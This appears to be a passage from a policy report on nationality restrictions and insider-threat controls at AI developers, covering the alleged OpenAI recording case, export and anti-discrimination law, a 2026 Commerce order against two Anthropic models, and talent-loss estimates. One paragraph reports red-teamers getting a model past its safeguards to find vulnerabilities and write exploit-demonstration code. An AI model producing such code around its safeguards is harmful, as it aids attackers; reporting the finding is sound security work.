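Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room, had been a US permanent resident since September 2020, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. The US Department of Justice charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, according to its *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). A grand jury indicted him for illegal interception on 27 October, according to World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*. He faces up to five years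 in prison and has pleaded not guilty.

According to the complaint, office cameras recorded him near the conference room nearly a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use the room. After finding the microphone, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and The Times of Israel reported that the camera filmed him checking behind the television where the microphone had been.

Prosecutors first left his motive open, writing in an October filing that he might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, "or both". They also cited WhatsApp messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Hindustan Times' *FBI Explores Espionage Case Against Saudi OpenAI Suspect* adds that he allegedly said he wouldn't leave until his OpenAI stock had vested. It also reports that the FBI was considering an economic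 espionage charge, which might rest on a plan to offer material to the Saudis later, even if they had never recruited him.

The allegations had grown by late November. Prosecutors said investigators had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations, and that he had uploaded some of them to Dropbox, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times, puts the total at more than 160 hours and says at least one recording was of a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Prosecutors also say he was in contact with the Saudi communications minister and had searched for internal information about OpenAI's meetings with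 Saudi officials. They allege that he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. If so, the microphone went undetected for much longer than the two days suggested by the original complaint before a security sweep found it on 30 September.

Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers say the government has no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. The judge, Vince Chhabria, reportedly doubted whether Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge.

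Nobody has alleged that Alfozan was coerced. In one message the royal contact told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, which is an appeal to patriotism. His wife and baby left the United States the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors said a member of the Saudi military had bought. The defence replied that this man was the wife's brother-in-law and had used no military funds. An employer who screens for foreign ties would also find such a tie hard to interpret, because a relative can be both an ordinary family member and a route to a foreign state.

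Antena 3 also reports that Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee. Rates calculated for very small groups are misleading, since a criminal charge against one person out of one gives a rate of 100%.

### Which rules would have applied

The table shows which of five kinds of rule apply to these cases and to those of Fondren and Gregg Bergersen, the two American defence officials who gave secrets to Kuo. The named-country bar covers citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as at the nuclear weapons laboratories. "Applies" means that the rule would have restricted the person's access, not that it would have prevented the loss.

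| Person and outcome | Foreign-person bar | Named-country bar | Citizens only | Exposure-based screening | Structural controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google; convicted | Applies only if he had no green card | Applies | Applies | Probably flags his business in China | Could block copying and uploads |
| Alfozan, OpenAI; denies the charge | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies until he naturalises | Probably flags his Saudi contacts | Could help through locked rooms and earlier sweeps |
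| Alzabarah, Twitter; accused, never tried | Applies only if he had no green card | Does not apply | Applies | Depends on his known ties | Could limit searches of user data |
| Abouammo, Twitter; convicted | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Flags him only if his Saudi contacts were known | Could limit searches of user data |
| Fondren, US defence official; convicted | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Should flag his contact in China | Could help little, since he wrote reports from what he knew |
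| Bergersen, US defence official; convicted | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Might miss his friendship with Kuo | Could help if he was unable to take documents out |

These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so success rates calculated from them would be unreliable, but they can still help check what each rule would do. A foreign-person bar would not exclude Alfozan, because he has a green card and export law does not count green-card holders as foreign persons. A citizens-only rule would have excluded him when he was arrested, but might not have for much longer, because his naturalisation interview was scheduled for 6 November, four weeks later. Of the four people in the table who were convicted, the citizens-only rule would have excluded only Ding.

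Fondren's case is evidence against relying on exposure-based screening. Herbig reports that Fondren travelled to China as Kuo's guest, played golf there with Kuo's contact and exchanged dozens of emails with him. In 2001 Fondren returned to government work and regained a Top Secret clearance. The officials who checked him either missed the relationship or decided it didn't matter, and they had far more power to investigate than an AI company would have.

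Structural controls fit Ding's case best, because a company can stop a work laptop from sending text to a personal account. They fit Bergersen's case less well, because he handed Kuo a classified report in a rental car and waited while Kuo copied long passages by hand in a restaurant. Once the report was out of the building, an electronic limit on copying would not have stopped this.

The same case shows how a state can get secrets without placing one of its own nationals inside an agency. The contact in China worked through Kuo, a Taiwanese-born American, who cultivated two US officials. Kuo told Bergersen the information was for Taiwan, and Bergersen believed him. A bar on Chinese citizens would have made no difference. But Kuo relied on friendship, gambling trips and the promise of a job, so the case is weaker evidence that a state could switch from researchers whose parents it can threaten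 to researchers whose parents it cannot reach.

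## What the law requires and what it forbids

American employers can't freely choose whether to treat researchers differently by nationality. Export law sometimes requires them to keep a foreign researcher away from certain technology until the government grants a licence, while discrimination law often forbids them from turning someone away because of citizenship.

The two bodies of law conflict less than they seem to, because they distinguish foreigners from everyone else in nearly the same way. Employers mostly get into legal trouble when they restrict more people than export law does, for example with a citizens-only rule.

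### Who counts as a foreign person

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover civilian technology with military uses. One EAR rule covers deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals, such as refugees and people with asylum. Everyone else counts as a foreign person, including students on student visas and researchers on H-1Bs, the usual visa for skilled workers.

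BIS takes its definition of a protected individual from 8 U.S.C. 1324b, the federal statute against citizenship discrimination in hiring. An employer therefore doesn't need a deemed-export licence for anyone that statute protects.

### How a deemed export works

An AI developer that wants to show an engineer designs for advanced chips must first classify the designs, because the EAR control technology by detailed categories. It must then work out what would count as a release. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's staff, counts demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as releases, as well as transmissions of data, so a colleague's explanation at a whiteboard can be an export.

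International Trade Compliance Update explains that a company needs a licence to share designs with an engineer who is a foreign person only if it would need one to send them to the engineer's country. It might need a licence for a Chinese engineer but not for a British colleague.

BIS judges the licence application by its policy for exports to the engineer's country. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials can attach conditions to their approval, such as the safeguards in a technology control plan.

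Like other vetting, this review is poor at detecting coercion. It affects a coerced engineer mainly by denying access, or by delaying it while officials decide.

### Which country counts

If someone has had more than one foreign nationality, BIS uses their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. In one BIS example, a Chinese citizen who later became Canadian counts as Canadian.

The State Department is stricter. It administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and the technical data behind them. Under the ITAR, according to Boston College, a release counts as an export to every country where the recipient has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residence. University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* describes the test slightly differently, as based on birthplace and all current citizenships. The table applies both sets of rules to hypothetical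 researchers in the United States.

| Researcher | Country under the EAR | Countries under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | China | China |
| Born a Chinese citizen, now Canadian, on a work visa | Canada | China and Canada |
| Born a Canadian citizen, with parents now living in Wuhan, on a work visa | Canada | Canada |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | None | None |
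| Naturalised American with parents in Wuhan | None | None |

BIS's inspector general once recommended using country of birth instead. According to Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms, the inspector general worried that people from sensitive countries could get technology without scrutiny after becoming citizens or residents of another country. BIS rejected the recommendation.

A supporter of nationality restrictions could reasonably agree with the inspector general, since Canadian citizenship doesn't protect a researcher's parents in China. But a birthplace test would miss the Canadian-born researcher in the third row.

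Whether the EAR or the ITAR applies matters a great deal for Chinese nationals, because ITAR policy is to refuse them licences. Just Security points out that an AI developer can't always know in advance which applies. A researcher testing whether a model can help design a weapon might receive military technical data before anyone has classified the answer. Just Security proposes keeping Chinese nationals off work designed to draw out weapons information, such as some chemical and biological tests, while letting them use the models for other purposes.

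### The status of model weights

No entry on the Commerce Department's control list now covers model weights as such. In January 2025, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models as part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which also set worldwide licensing rules for advanced chips. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

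The entry for weights, 4E091, remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule removed it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also reports the removal. The rule is mostly about access to chips in foreign data centres, and BIS (2026) didn't mention weights when announcing it.

A developer still has to consider export law when it employs foreign persons. Chip designs and other technology remain controlled, and a model's answers can count as controlled technology even if the model itself does not. But a company can no longer cite 4E091 as requiring it to keep foreign staff away from model weights. If it restricts their access anyway, it will probably need another legal basis or have to defend the restriction as its own choice.

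The government can also use an "is informed" letter to impose a licence requirement on a single company. The November rule adds another power of this kind, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### The June 2026 letter

Anthropic received such a letter three days after releasing two versions of one model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

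Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from senior officials to withdraw the models voluntarily.

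The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence before releasing either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the requirement covered deemed exports and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone in response.

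Anthropic described the order as covering "foreign nationals", while Lutnick used the legal term "foreign person". An employee with a green card is a foreign national in ordinary speech but not a foreign person under the EAR, so under Lutnick's wording Anthropic needed a licence for a researcher on a work visa but not for a permanent resident. The order created similar duties for Anthropic's customers. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned employers that they might have to stop their foreign staff from using the models, even through internal software.

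Lutnick's stated reason, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, was a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. He did not cite coercion of staff. He relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on another that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach hostile military intelligence services.

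The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq), thought the concern about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis but found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person in the world. A Canadian at Anthropic needed a licence because of a risk from other countries.

The department's authority to do this is also doubtful. Its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export control if the provider transferred no technology or source code. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes how hard it is to say what counts as an export when a model stays on American servers and people abroad use it through the cloud.

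Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the required process of interagency review and public notice. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

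Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. The list had roughly 100 organisations, according to Lau and colleagues. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and the right to change the list at any time. For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence for Fable 5, which was designed for the public.

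On 30 June Lutnick announced that the controls "are withdrawn" and that neither model still needed a licence, even for deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Anthropic restored access the next day. It had trained a new safeguard to block the technique in Amazon's report and promised the government earlier access to some future models. Lutnick wrote that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if the company breaks its commitments. Kessler later warned other developers that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

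The episode is weak evidence that the government considered Anthropic's foreign staff dangerous, since Lutnick cleared all of them for Mythos 5 at the same time as the most trusted customers. But some officials may want a separate rule for foreign staff. Just Security cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models, and dropped the idea from an executive order after the industry objected.

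### Whom discrimination law protects

Three federal statutes limit the nationality rules that an employer can adopt voluntarily. The most direct is 8 U.S.C. 1324b, which Congress passed in 1986. It bars employers with at least four staff from firing or refusing to hire a protected individual because of citizenship status.

Citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents are protected individuals. A permanent resident can lose this protection by not applying for naturalisation within six months of becoming eligible. People on temporary visas don't have it. The statute covers hiring, recruitment and firing, so it generally doesn't apply when a company moves an existing employee to another project.

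An employer has a defence under this statute if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it to discriminate by citizenship, or if the attorney general finds that the discrimination is essential for doing business with the government. A separate provision lets an employer prefer a citizen over an equally qualified foreigner, but it applies only to a choice between two individuals, so it doesn't justify a blanket rule.

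Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating based on national origin. The Supreme Court decided in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co.* (1973) that national origin means the country a person or their ancestors came from, not citizenship. Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in Texas, applied to be a seamstress at Farah, which hired only citizens. She lost. Nearly all the workers at the San Antonio plant were of Mexican descent, so it was hard to argue that Farah was rejecting people for their Mexican origin.

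The Court added that a citizenship rule is unlawful if it has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. An AI developer with a citizens-only rule and many Chinese-born American employees could try to rely on *Espinoza*. A developer that hired Canadians and Indians but no Chinese citizens would have a weaker defence, because it would single out one country's citizens rather than treat all foreigners alike.

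Title VII also covers decisions that 1324b leaves out. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a transfer as discriminatory has to show only some harm, not serious harm. Taking a researcher off a leading project because of national origin could therefore be unlawful even if their salary stays the same.

The statute's security exception lets an employer refuse a job to someone who has not met a national security requirement, such as a clearance, under a federal programme. The exception doesn't cover requirements the company created itself.

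The third statute, section 1981, dates from 1866 and gives "all persons" the same right to make contracts as white citizens. Courts have applied it to discrimination against noncitizens, but they disagree about whether it binds private employers. The federal appeals court in New Orleans held in 1987 that the statute does not cover private discrimination against noncitizens, while the one in New York held in 1998 that it does.

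In a 2024 case against Meta, the federal appeals court for California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, ruled that section 1981 protects American citizens from employers who prefer visa holders. A court that accepts such a claim from citizens would probably accept one from foreigners too. For a researcher on a temporary visa, section 1981 may be the only federal basis for a claim of discrimination based on citizenship alone.

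### General Motors and SpaceX

Two Justice Department cases concerned employers that went further than export law required. In one, General Motors agreed in April 2023 to pay a civil penalty of $365,000. The department had found that the company combined its export checks with its checks on the right to work, and required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. Permanent residents don't need an export licence, and they can prove their right to work in other ways.

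The passport requirement was also bad security, because it made a job depend on a document that a foreign government can refuse to renew.

In August 2023 the department sued SpaceX, alleging that from 2018 to 2022 the company had discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying and had refused to hire them. SpaceX had said that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. This was wrong, because export law does not treat refugees and people granted asylum as foreign persons either.

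SpaceX challenged the constitutionality of the department's administrative proceedings, and a federal judge in Texas put them on hold in November 2023. The department moved to drop the case in February 2025, after the change of administration, and nobody ruled on whether SpaceX had discriminated.

These outcomes make the risk of government enforcement hard to predict. An administration that wants companies to hire more Americans may have little interest in suing one for hiring only Americans. But rejected applicants can bring their own claims under all three statutes, and a rule adopted in 2026 may still be in force under the next president.

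### Why a voluntary rule is riskier

Two hypothetical companies restrict who can join a team with access to an unreleased model. The first has received a letter like Anthropic's and needs a licence for foreign persons. The second has received no such letter, but its security chief thinks a citizens-only rule would be safer. Three people apply to both companies: a Chinese citizen with a green card, a refugee from Iran and a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa.

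The first company can hire the permanent resident and the refugee without a licence. It needs a licence before it can give the H-1B holder access to the model, and can cite the government's order if that applicant complains. The second company rejects all three. The permanent resident and the refugee have clear claims under 1324b, and the company can't use the exception because nobody required its rule. The H-1B holder has no claim under that provision but could sue under section 1981, or under Title VII if there is evidence that the real reason was Chinese origin.

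The second company would reduce its exposure under 1324b if it barred only foreign persons. It would then mainly exclude people on temporary visas, who have the least protection from such rules and can be harmed the most by losing a job. An H-1B holder who loses a job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. A company that dismisses a Chinese researcher to prevent coercion may therefore send that researcher back within the Chinese government's reach.

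Government penalties are small for a frontier developer. General Motors paid $365,000, while in the running example, excluding 50 nationals was worth $15 million to $25 million a year to a company with good controls if one theft would cost $1 billion. Private claims could be much larger, because AI researchers are highly paid and section 1981 has no cap on damages. If ten excluded researchers each lost two years' pay at $2 million a year, they would lose $40 million in total. The real figure would probably be lower, since leading researchers can find new jobs quickly. But a company that adopts a voluntary rule when its controls are already good could face legal costs that exceed the rule's benefit.

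Legislation could remove much of this risk. If Congress required the restriction, as it has at the nuclear weapons laboratories, the employer would qualify for the exception in 1324b. A Pentagon contract that required citizens for certain work would have a similar effect, but only for that work. Advocates of nationality restrictions therefore have a good legal reason to seek a statute rather than ask companies to act alone.

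### The legal cost of neutral vetting

Exposure-based screening avoids a citizenship rule, but it can still lead to a claim under Title VII if it has an unequal effect. In the earlier example, a screen for relatives in the coercing state flagged 40 of the 50 nationals and 15 of the other 150 researchers. If everyone flagged lost access, 20% of the nationals would keep it, compared with 90% of the others, a ratio of 22%. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80% is a sign of unequal effect.

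The employer could defend the screen by showing that it was related to the job and necessary for the business. That defense might be persuasive for employees who can copy the weights, but hardly for those who work on billing. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give cases based on unequal effect a low priority, but employees can still sue. The legal risk is much smaller if the employer responds to a flag by giving the employee a security contact and help for their family, because the employee then loses nothing.

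Employers also worry that employment rules forbid asking staff for their citizenship and country of origin, which BIS wants for a licence application. The bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* includes an entry on this concern. The General Motors case suggests that it is safer to ask everyone the same questions and to keep the export check separate from the right-to-work check.

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act also constrains an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employer has to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission and let that person request a copy of the report.

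Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He said a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

His objection is particularly strong in cases of coercion. Suppose an investigator discovers that an intelligence officer has visited an engineer's father. If the engineer is already under pressure, her handler could order her to request the report, then use it to learn what the investigators know and perhaps how they found out. But disclosure can also help, because an engineer who hasn't given in might learn about the visit from the report, and someone the investigator has confused with another person could correct the mistake.

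The act is a smaller obstacle to neutral measures than Lyons's testimony may suggest. It mainly covers reports by outside firms, so a company can still ask its staff directly about relatives, property and travel. It doesn't affect two-person approval or isolated storage. But it is a serious problem for a company that wants to check the answers, because that usually takes an outside investigator.

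Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information to itself and give the company only a recommendation about access. This would protect sources, but an engineer would find it hard to challenge a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it. Just Security also suggests that Congress could override the state's procedural rules for a few sensitive AI jobs.

### A Dutch ruling on Iranian nationals

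In the United States, an employer is usually on safer legal ground when the government has required its nationality rule, but a Dutch case shows that the government's rule can itself be unlawful. In 2006 the UN Security Council called on states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranian nationals in subjects that would help Iran's sensitive nuclear activities. The Dutch government responded by barring Iranian nationals from certain nuclear sites and master's programmes unless they obtained an exemption.

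Several people affected by the rules sued and won at each level. In December 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the finding that the rules were unlawful discrimination. The government had a serious security purpose and a UN resolution that referred to Iranian nationals, but it had not adequately justified singling people out by nationality.

The ruling doesn't bind American courts, and a government could still justify a narrower rule under it with better evidence. It matters most to developers with offices in Europe, because they can't assume that a restriction required or allowed in San Francisco would be lawful in Amsterdam.

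### Measures compared

The table covers private employers in the United States, and the California act applies only in California. "By choice" means that no law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the measure.

| Measure | Legal basis | Main legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Same access controls for everyone | Employer's ordinary control of its systems | Very little |
| Questions about exposure for everyone, followed by help | Employer's own policy | Little, if answers don't affect jobs or access |
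| Exposure-based screening that limits access | Employer's own policy, with a defence of business necessity | Title VII claims over unequal effect |
| Background report by an outside firm | California's act, with notice and written permission | Claims over missing notice or permission; the person can request a copy |
| Licence before a foreign person receives controlled technology | EAR or ITAR | Export penalties for skipping it; 1324b claims if the employer extends it to protected individuals |
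| Bar on foreign persons, by choice | None specific | Possible section 1981 claims, and Title VII claims over national origin |
| Bar on one country's citizens, by choice | None specific | 1324b claims by permanent residents and other protected individuals; stronger Title VII claims; possible section 1981 claims |
| Citizens only, by choice | None specific | 1324b claims by permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum; possible section 1981 claims |
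| Citizens only, as a law or government contract requires | The law or contract, through the exception in 1324b | Much less for the jobs it covers; full exposure if the employer applies it more widely |

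## What talent costs each side accepts

A company that adopts a nationality rule, even a lawful one, can lose the researchers whose work makes its secrets worth stealing. Strict controls on everyone keep those researchers but slow the whole staff down. Both sides therefore give up some progress for security, though each tends to mention only the progress lost under the other's approach.

### How much American AI depends on foreign researchers

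The most widely quoted estimate comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It used AI papers from 2010 to 2021 to list the top 100 authors at American institutions by number of papers, by citations and by h-index, which combines the two. The three lists overlapped and contained 217 people in all. At least 152 of them, or 70%, were born or had studied abroad. CSET estimated that 50 came from China and 14 from India.

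The 70% figure is a poor guide to who works at AI developers now. About 74% of the 217 researchers worked mainly at universities when they published, and most were late in their careers or retired by 2022. The figure can also include US citizens, because CSET's definition covers a Texan with an Oxford doctorate and someone who moved from Shanghai in 1995 and became an American twenty years ago.

The think tank MacroPolo used a narrower test, the country of a researcher's first degree. It studied authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the share with a first degree from China rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022. Among those working in the United States, 38% were originally from China and 37% were American, according to WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric,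 China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.*

The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to 600 randomly chosen papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Half of the authors had a first degree from China, as did about 35% of those at American institutions. The Economist cautioned that Chinese academics may have stronger incentives to present there, while many of America's best researchers work at secretive companies.

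Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) acknowledge in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that a first degree is only a "rough proxy" for origin. It is a worse proxy for citizenship. These studies count a graduate of Tsinghua University in Beijing as Chinese even if she has since become an American, and a bar on Chinese citizens wouldn't apply to her. They also count a Chinese citizen with a first degree from Berkeley as American, although the bar would exclude her.

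Just Security notes that company-level figures aren't public, so outsiders have only partial information about who works at the AI developers themselves. The Economist looked up 483 contributors to GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, but the list included marketing and design staff. When Meta set up a "superintelligence lab" in 2025, half of its researchers were from China, according to a leaked list. Infobae reported that Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said only half of the world's 300 top AI researchers were American. These figures don't show how many people a citizenship rule would remove from any one company.

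Some published figures probably greatly exaggerate how much Chinese AI talent works in the US. Just Security reports that 72% of China-educated AI researchers work at US institutions. A website called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which describes itself as version 3.0, has the same figure and puts the share still working in China at 11%, down from 16% in 2019. But the original tracker put the share working in China at 37% in 2019, according to Sheehan and Zhuang, and The Economist put it at 68% in 2025.

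### Whether suspicion drives researchers away

Most evidence on how restriction and suspicion affect researchers comes from the Justice Department's China Initiative and from research funders' investigations in the same years. The department charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of Chinese origin, before it ended the initiative in February 2022, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Some prosecutions failed, including that of MIT professor Gang Chen.

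Xie, Lin and colleagues, in *Caught in the crossfire*, used the institutions listed on more than 200 million scientific papers to track when scientists of Chinese descent left the United States. Departures rose by 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who moved went to China, according to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy. If few scientists were leaving before, a 75% rise could still mean few departures, and most China-born scientists intended to stay. Chinese universities were also improving at the time, so the China Initiative may not explain the whole rise.

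The same researchers surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent for the preprint *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022). Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers, 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had held federal grants now avoided applying. The sample consisted of people who were easy to reach and willing to answer, and the preprint warns that its results may exaggerate the problem because frightened scientists had more reason to respond. Scientists who have thought about leaving may also still stay.

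In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began asking universities to investigate undisclosed foreign support. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied how scientists' output changed after that, so it doesn't rely on what they report about themselves. It compared 35,140 life scientists who had written papers with scientists in China to 78,086 who had worked only with scientists in other foreign countries. It took the difference between the two groups' changes in output, so anything that affected both groups equally would cancel out.

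The scientists with Chinese collaborators published 2.1% fewer papers than they otherwise would have, and citations of their papers fell by 10.1%. The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, although China's strict COVID policies may have widened it later. Citations are an imperfect measure of scientific progress, and some of the fall could reflect lost contact with Chinese colleagues who would have cited the work.

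Jia and colleagues grouped scientists by their collaborations and estimate that only 28.5% of those with Chinese collaborators were of Asian heritage. The NIH's rules didn't mention nationality, although 90% of the cases that came to light involved China. The study is therefore evidence of what can happen when an institution investigates foreign ties under neutral rules. Asian scientists in the group suffered more than their colleagues despite the neutral wording. Defenders of exposure-based screening who cite the study against nationality bars also have to accept it as evidence against badly run screening.

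The evidence closest to AI is more mixed. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at American universities and found that about half had become professors in 2018 or later. The paper presents this as a sign that tensions had damaged the older generation. But it counted only current professors, and rapid hiring in the field would produce the same pattern.

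Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The 87 had lived through the China Initiative, visa delays and the pandemic, so suspicion alone doesn't seem to have driven many established AI researchers out.

American restrictions may have discouraged researchers from coming. According to Fortune (2026), Stanford's annual AI report found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017. The Economist found that the share of China-educated NeurIPS authors who stayed in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 68% in 2025. It attributes the change partly to better jobs and universities in China and partly to visa uncertainty, funding cuts and suspicion in the United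 States. Nobody has separated these causes well enough to predict the effect of another restriction.

### From universities to AI developers

In 12 interviews, scientists said that because of the NIH investigations they had lost NIH money, lost students and collaborators from China, and become reluctant to start joint projects there. The first and last of these harms hardly apply to an AI developer, since a researcher at OpenAI doesn't depend on NIH grants and presumably has no joint projects with Chinese universities. The company could still lose recruits from China.

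High pay probably makes laboratory staff more willing than professors to put up with suspicion, but it also means they have other offers. A leading AI researcher can change employers within weeks, while a professor may wait years for a comparable post, so a company could see the effects of an unpopular rule much sooner than a university.

There is almost no direct evidence from the companies. Infobae reported that after Abdulrahman Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI employees discussed whether the government would now press the company not to hire foreigners. This shows that people at a frontier developer share the worry, but not that anyone left. Anthropic does not seem to have published an estimate of the work it lost because of the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026.

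The closest example of an actual bar is at Lawrence Livermore, one of three US nuclear weapons laboratories. About 60 non-citizens, mostly from China, lost access to its campus in February 2025 and moved to a building off-site, according to Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security* (2025). One physicist could still run simulations, but others no longer had the equipment for their experiments. The three laboratories didn't answer questions about the effect on their research. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, opposed the bar but thought it would take years to understand the harm.

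### A break-even calculation

There is little direct evidence, but an illustrative calculation can show what each side has to believe. Suppose that excluding the coercing state's nationals slows a company by 10%, or 1.2 months of progress a year, and that a theft would erase a six-month lead. Exclusion is then worthwhile only if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 6).

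The 10% slowdown is an assumption, and the similar fall in citations after the NIH investigations doesn't support it. In the running example, exclusion removes 50 of 200 researchers, so progress would slow by 25% if it depended only on headcount and the company replaced nobody. The 10% figure rests on the assumption that new hires make up for much of the loss.

| Assumptions | Lead lost each year | Required cut in yearly chance of theft |
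|---|---|---|
| Exclusion slows the company by 10%; a theft costs six months | 1.2 months | 20 points |
| Exclusion slows it by 25%; a theft costs six months | 3 months | 50 points |
| A restriction on a few roles slows it by 1%; a theft costs six months | 0.12 months | 2 points |
| Exclusion slows it by 10% and speeds up a foreign rival by 5%; a theft costs six months | 1.8 months | 30 points |
| Exclusion slows it by 10%; a theft costs five years | 1.2 months | 2 points |

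In the running example without access controls, the chance of at least one successful coercion in a year is about 28%. Exclusion lowers it to 16% if the state redirects its approaches and to 7% if it doesn't. This cut of 12 to 21 points barely justifies slowing the company by 10%, and only if the state doesn't redirect. With good controls on model weights, the chance is already about 3%, so exclusion can't achieve the 20-point cut needed to justify that slowdown.

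Advocates of restrictions can fairly reply that they needn't exclude all 50 nationals. A rule for the few people who run critical systems or know complete methods might slow the company by only 1%, and would then be worthwhile if it cut the chance of theft by 2 points. For methods that researchers carry in memory, excluding all 50 cuts the yearly chance of theft by 10 to 17 points even with controls in place, so a narrow rule could achieve a fifth of that reduction and still be worthwhile.

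The 1% may be too low, because these people are often among the most productive in the company. Losing the person who understands a whole training run could hold up dozens of colleagues. A narrow rule could also affect people it doesn't cover, since a junior researcher who sees that her nationality will keep her from senior roles has a reason to leave early. If such departures slow the company by another 1%, the required cut doubles to 4 points.

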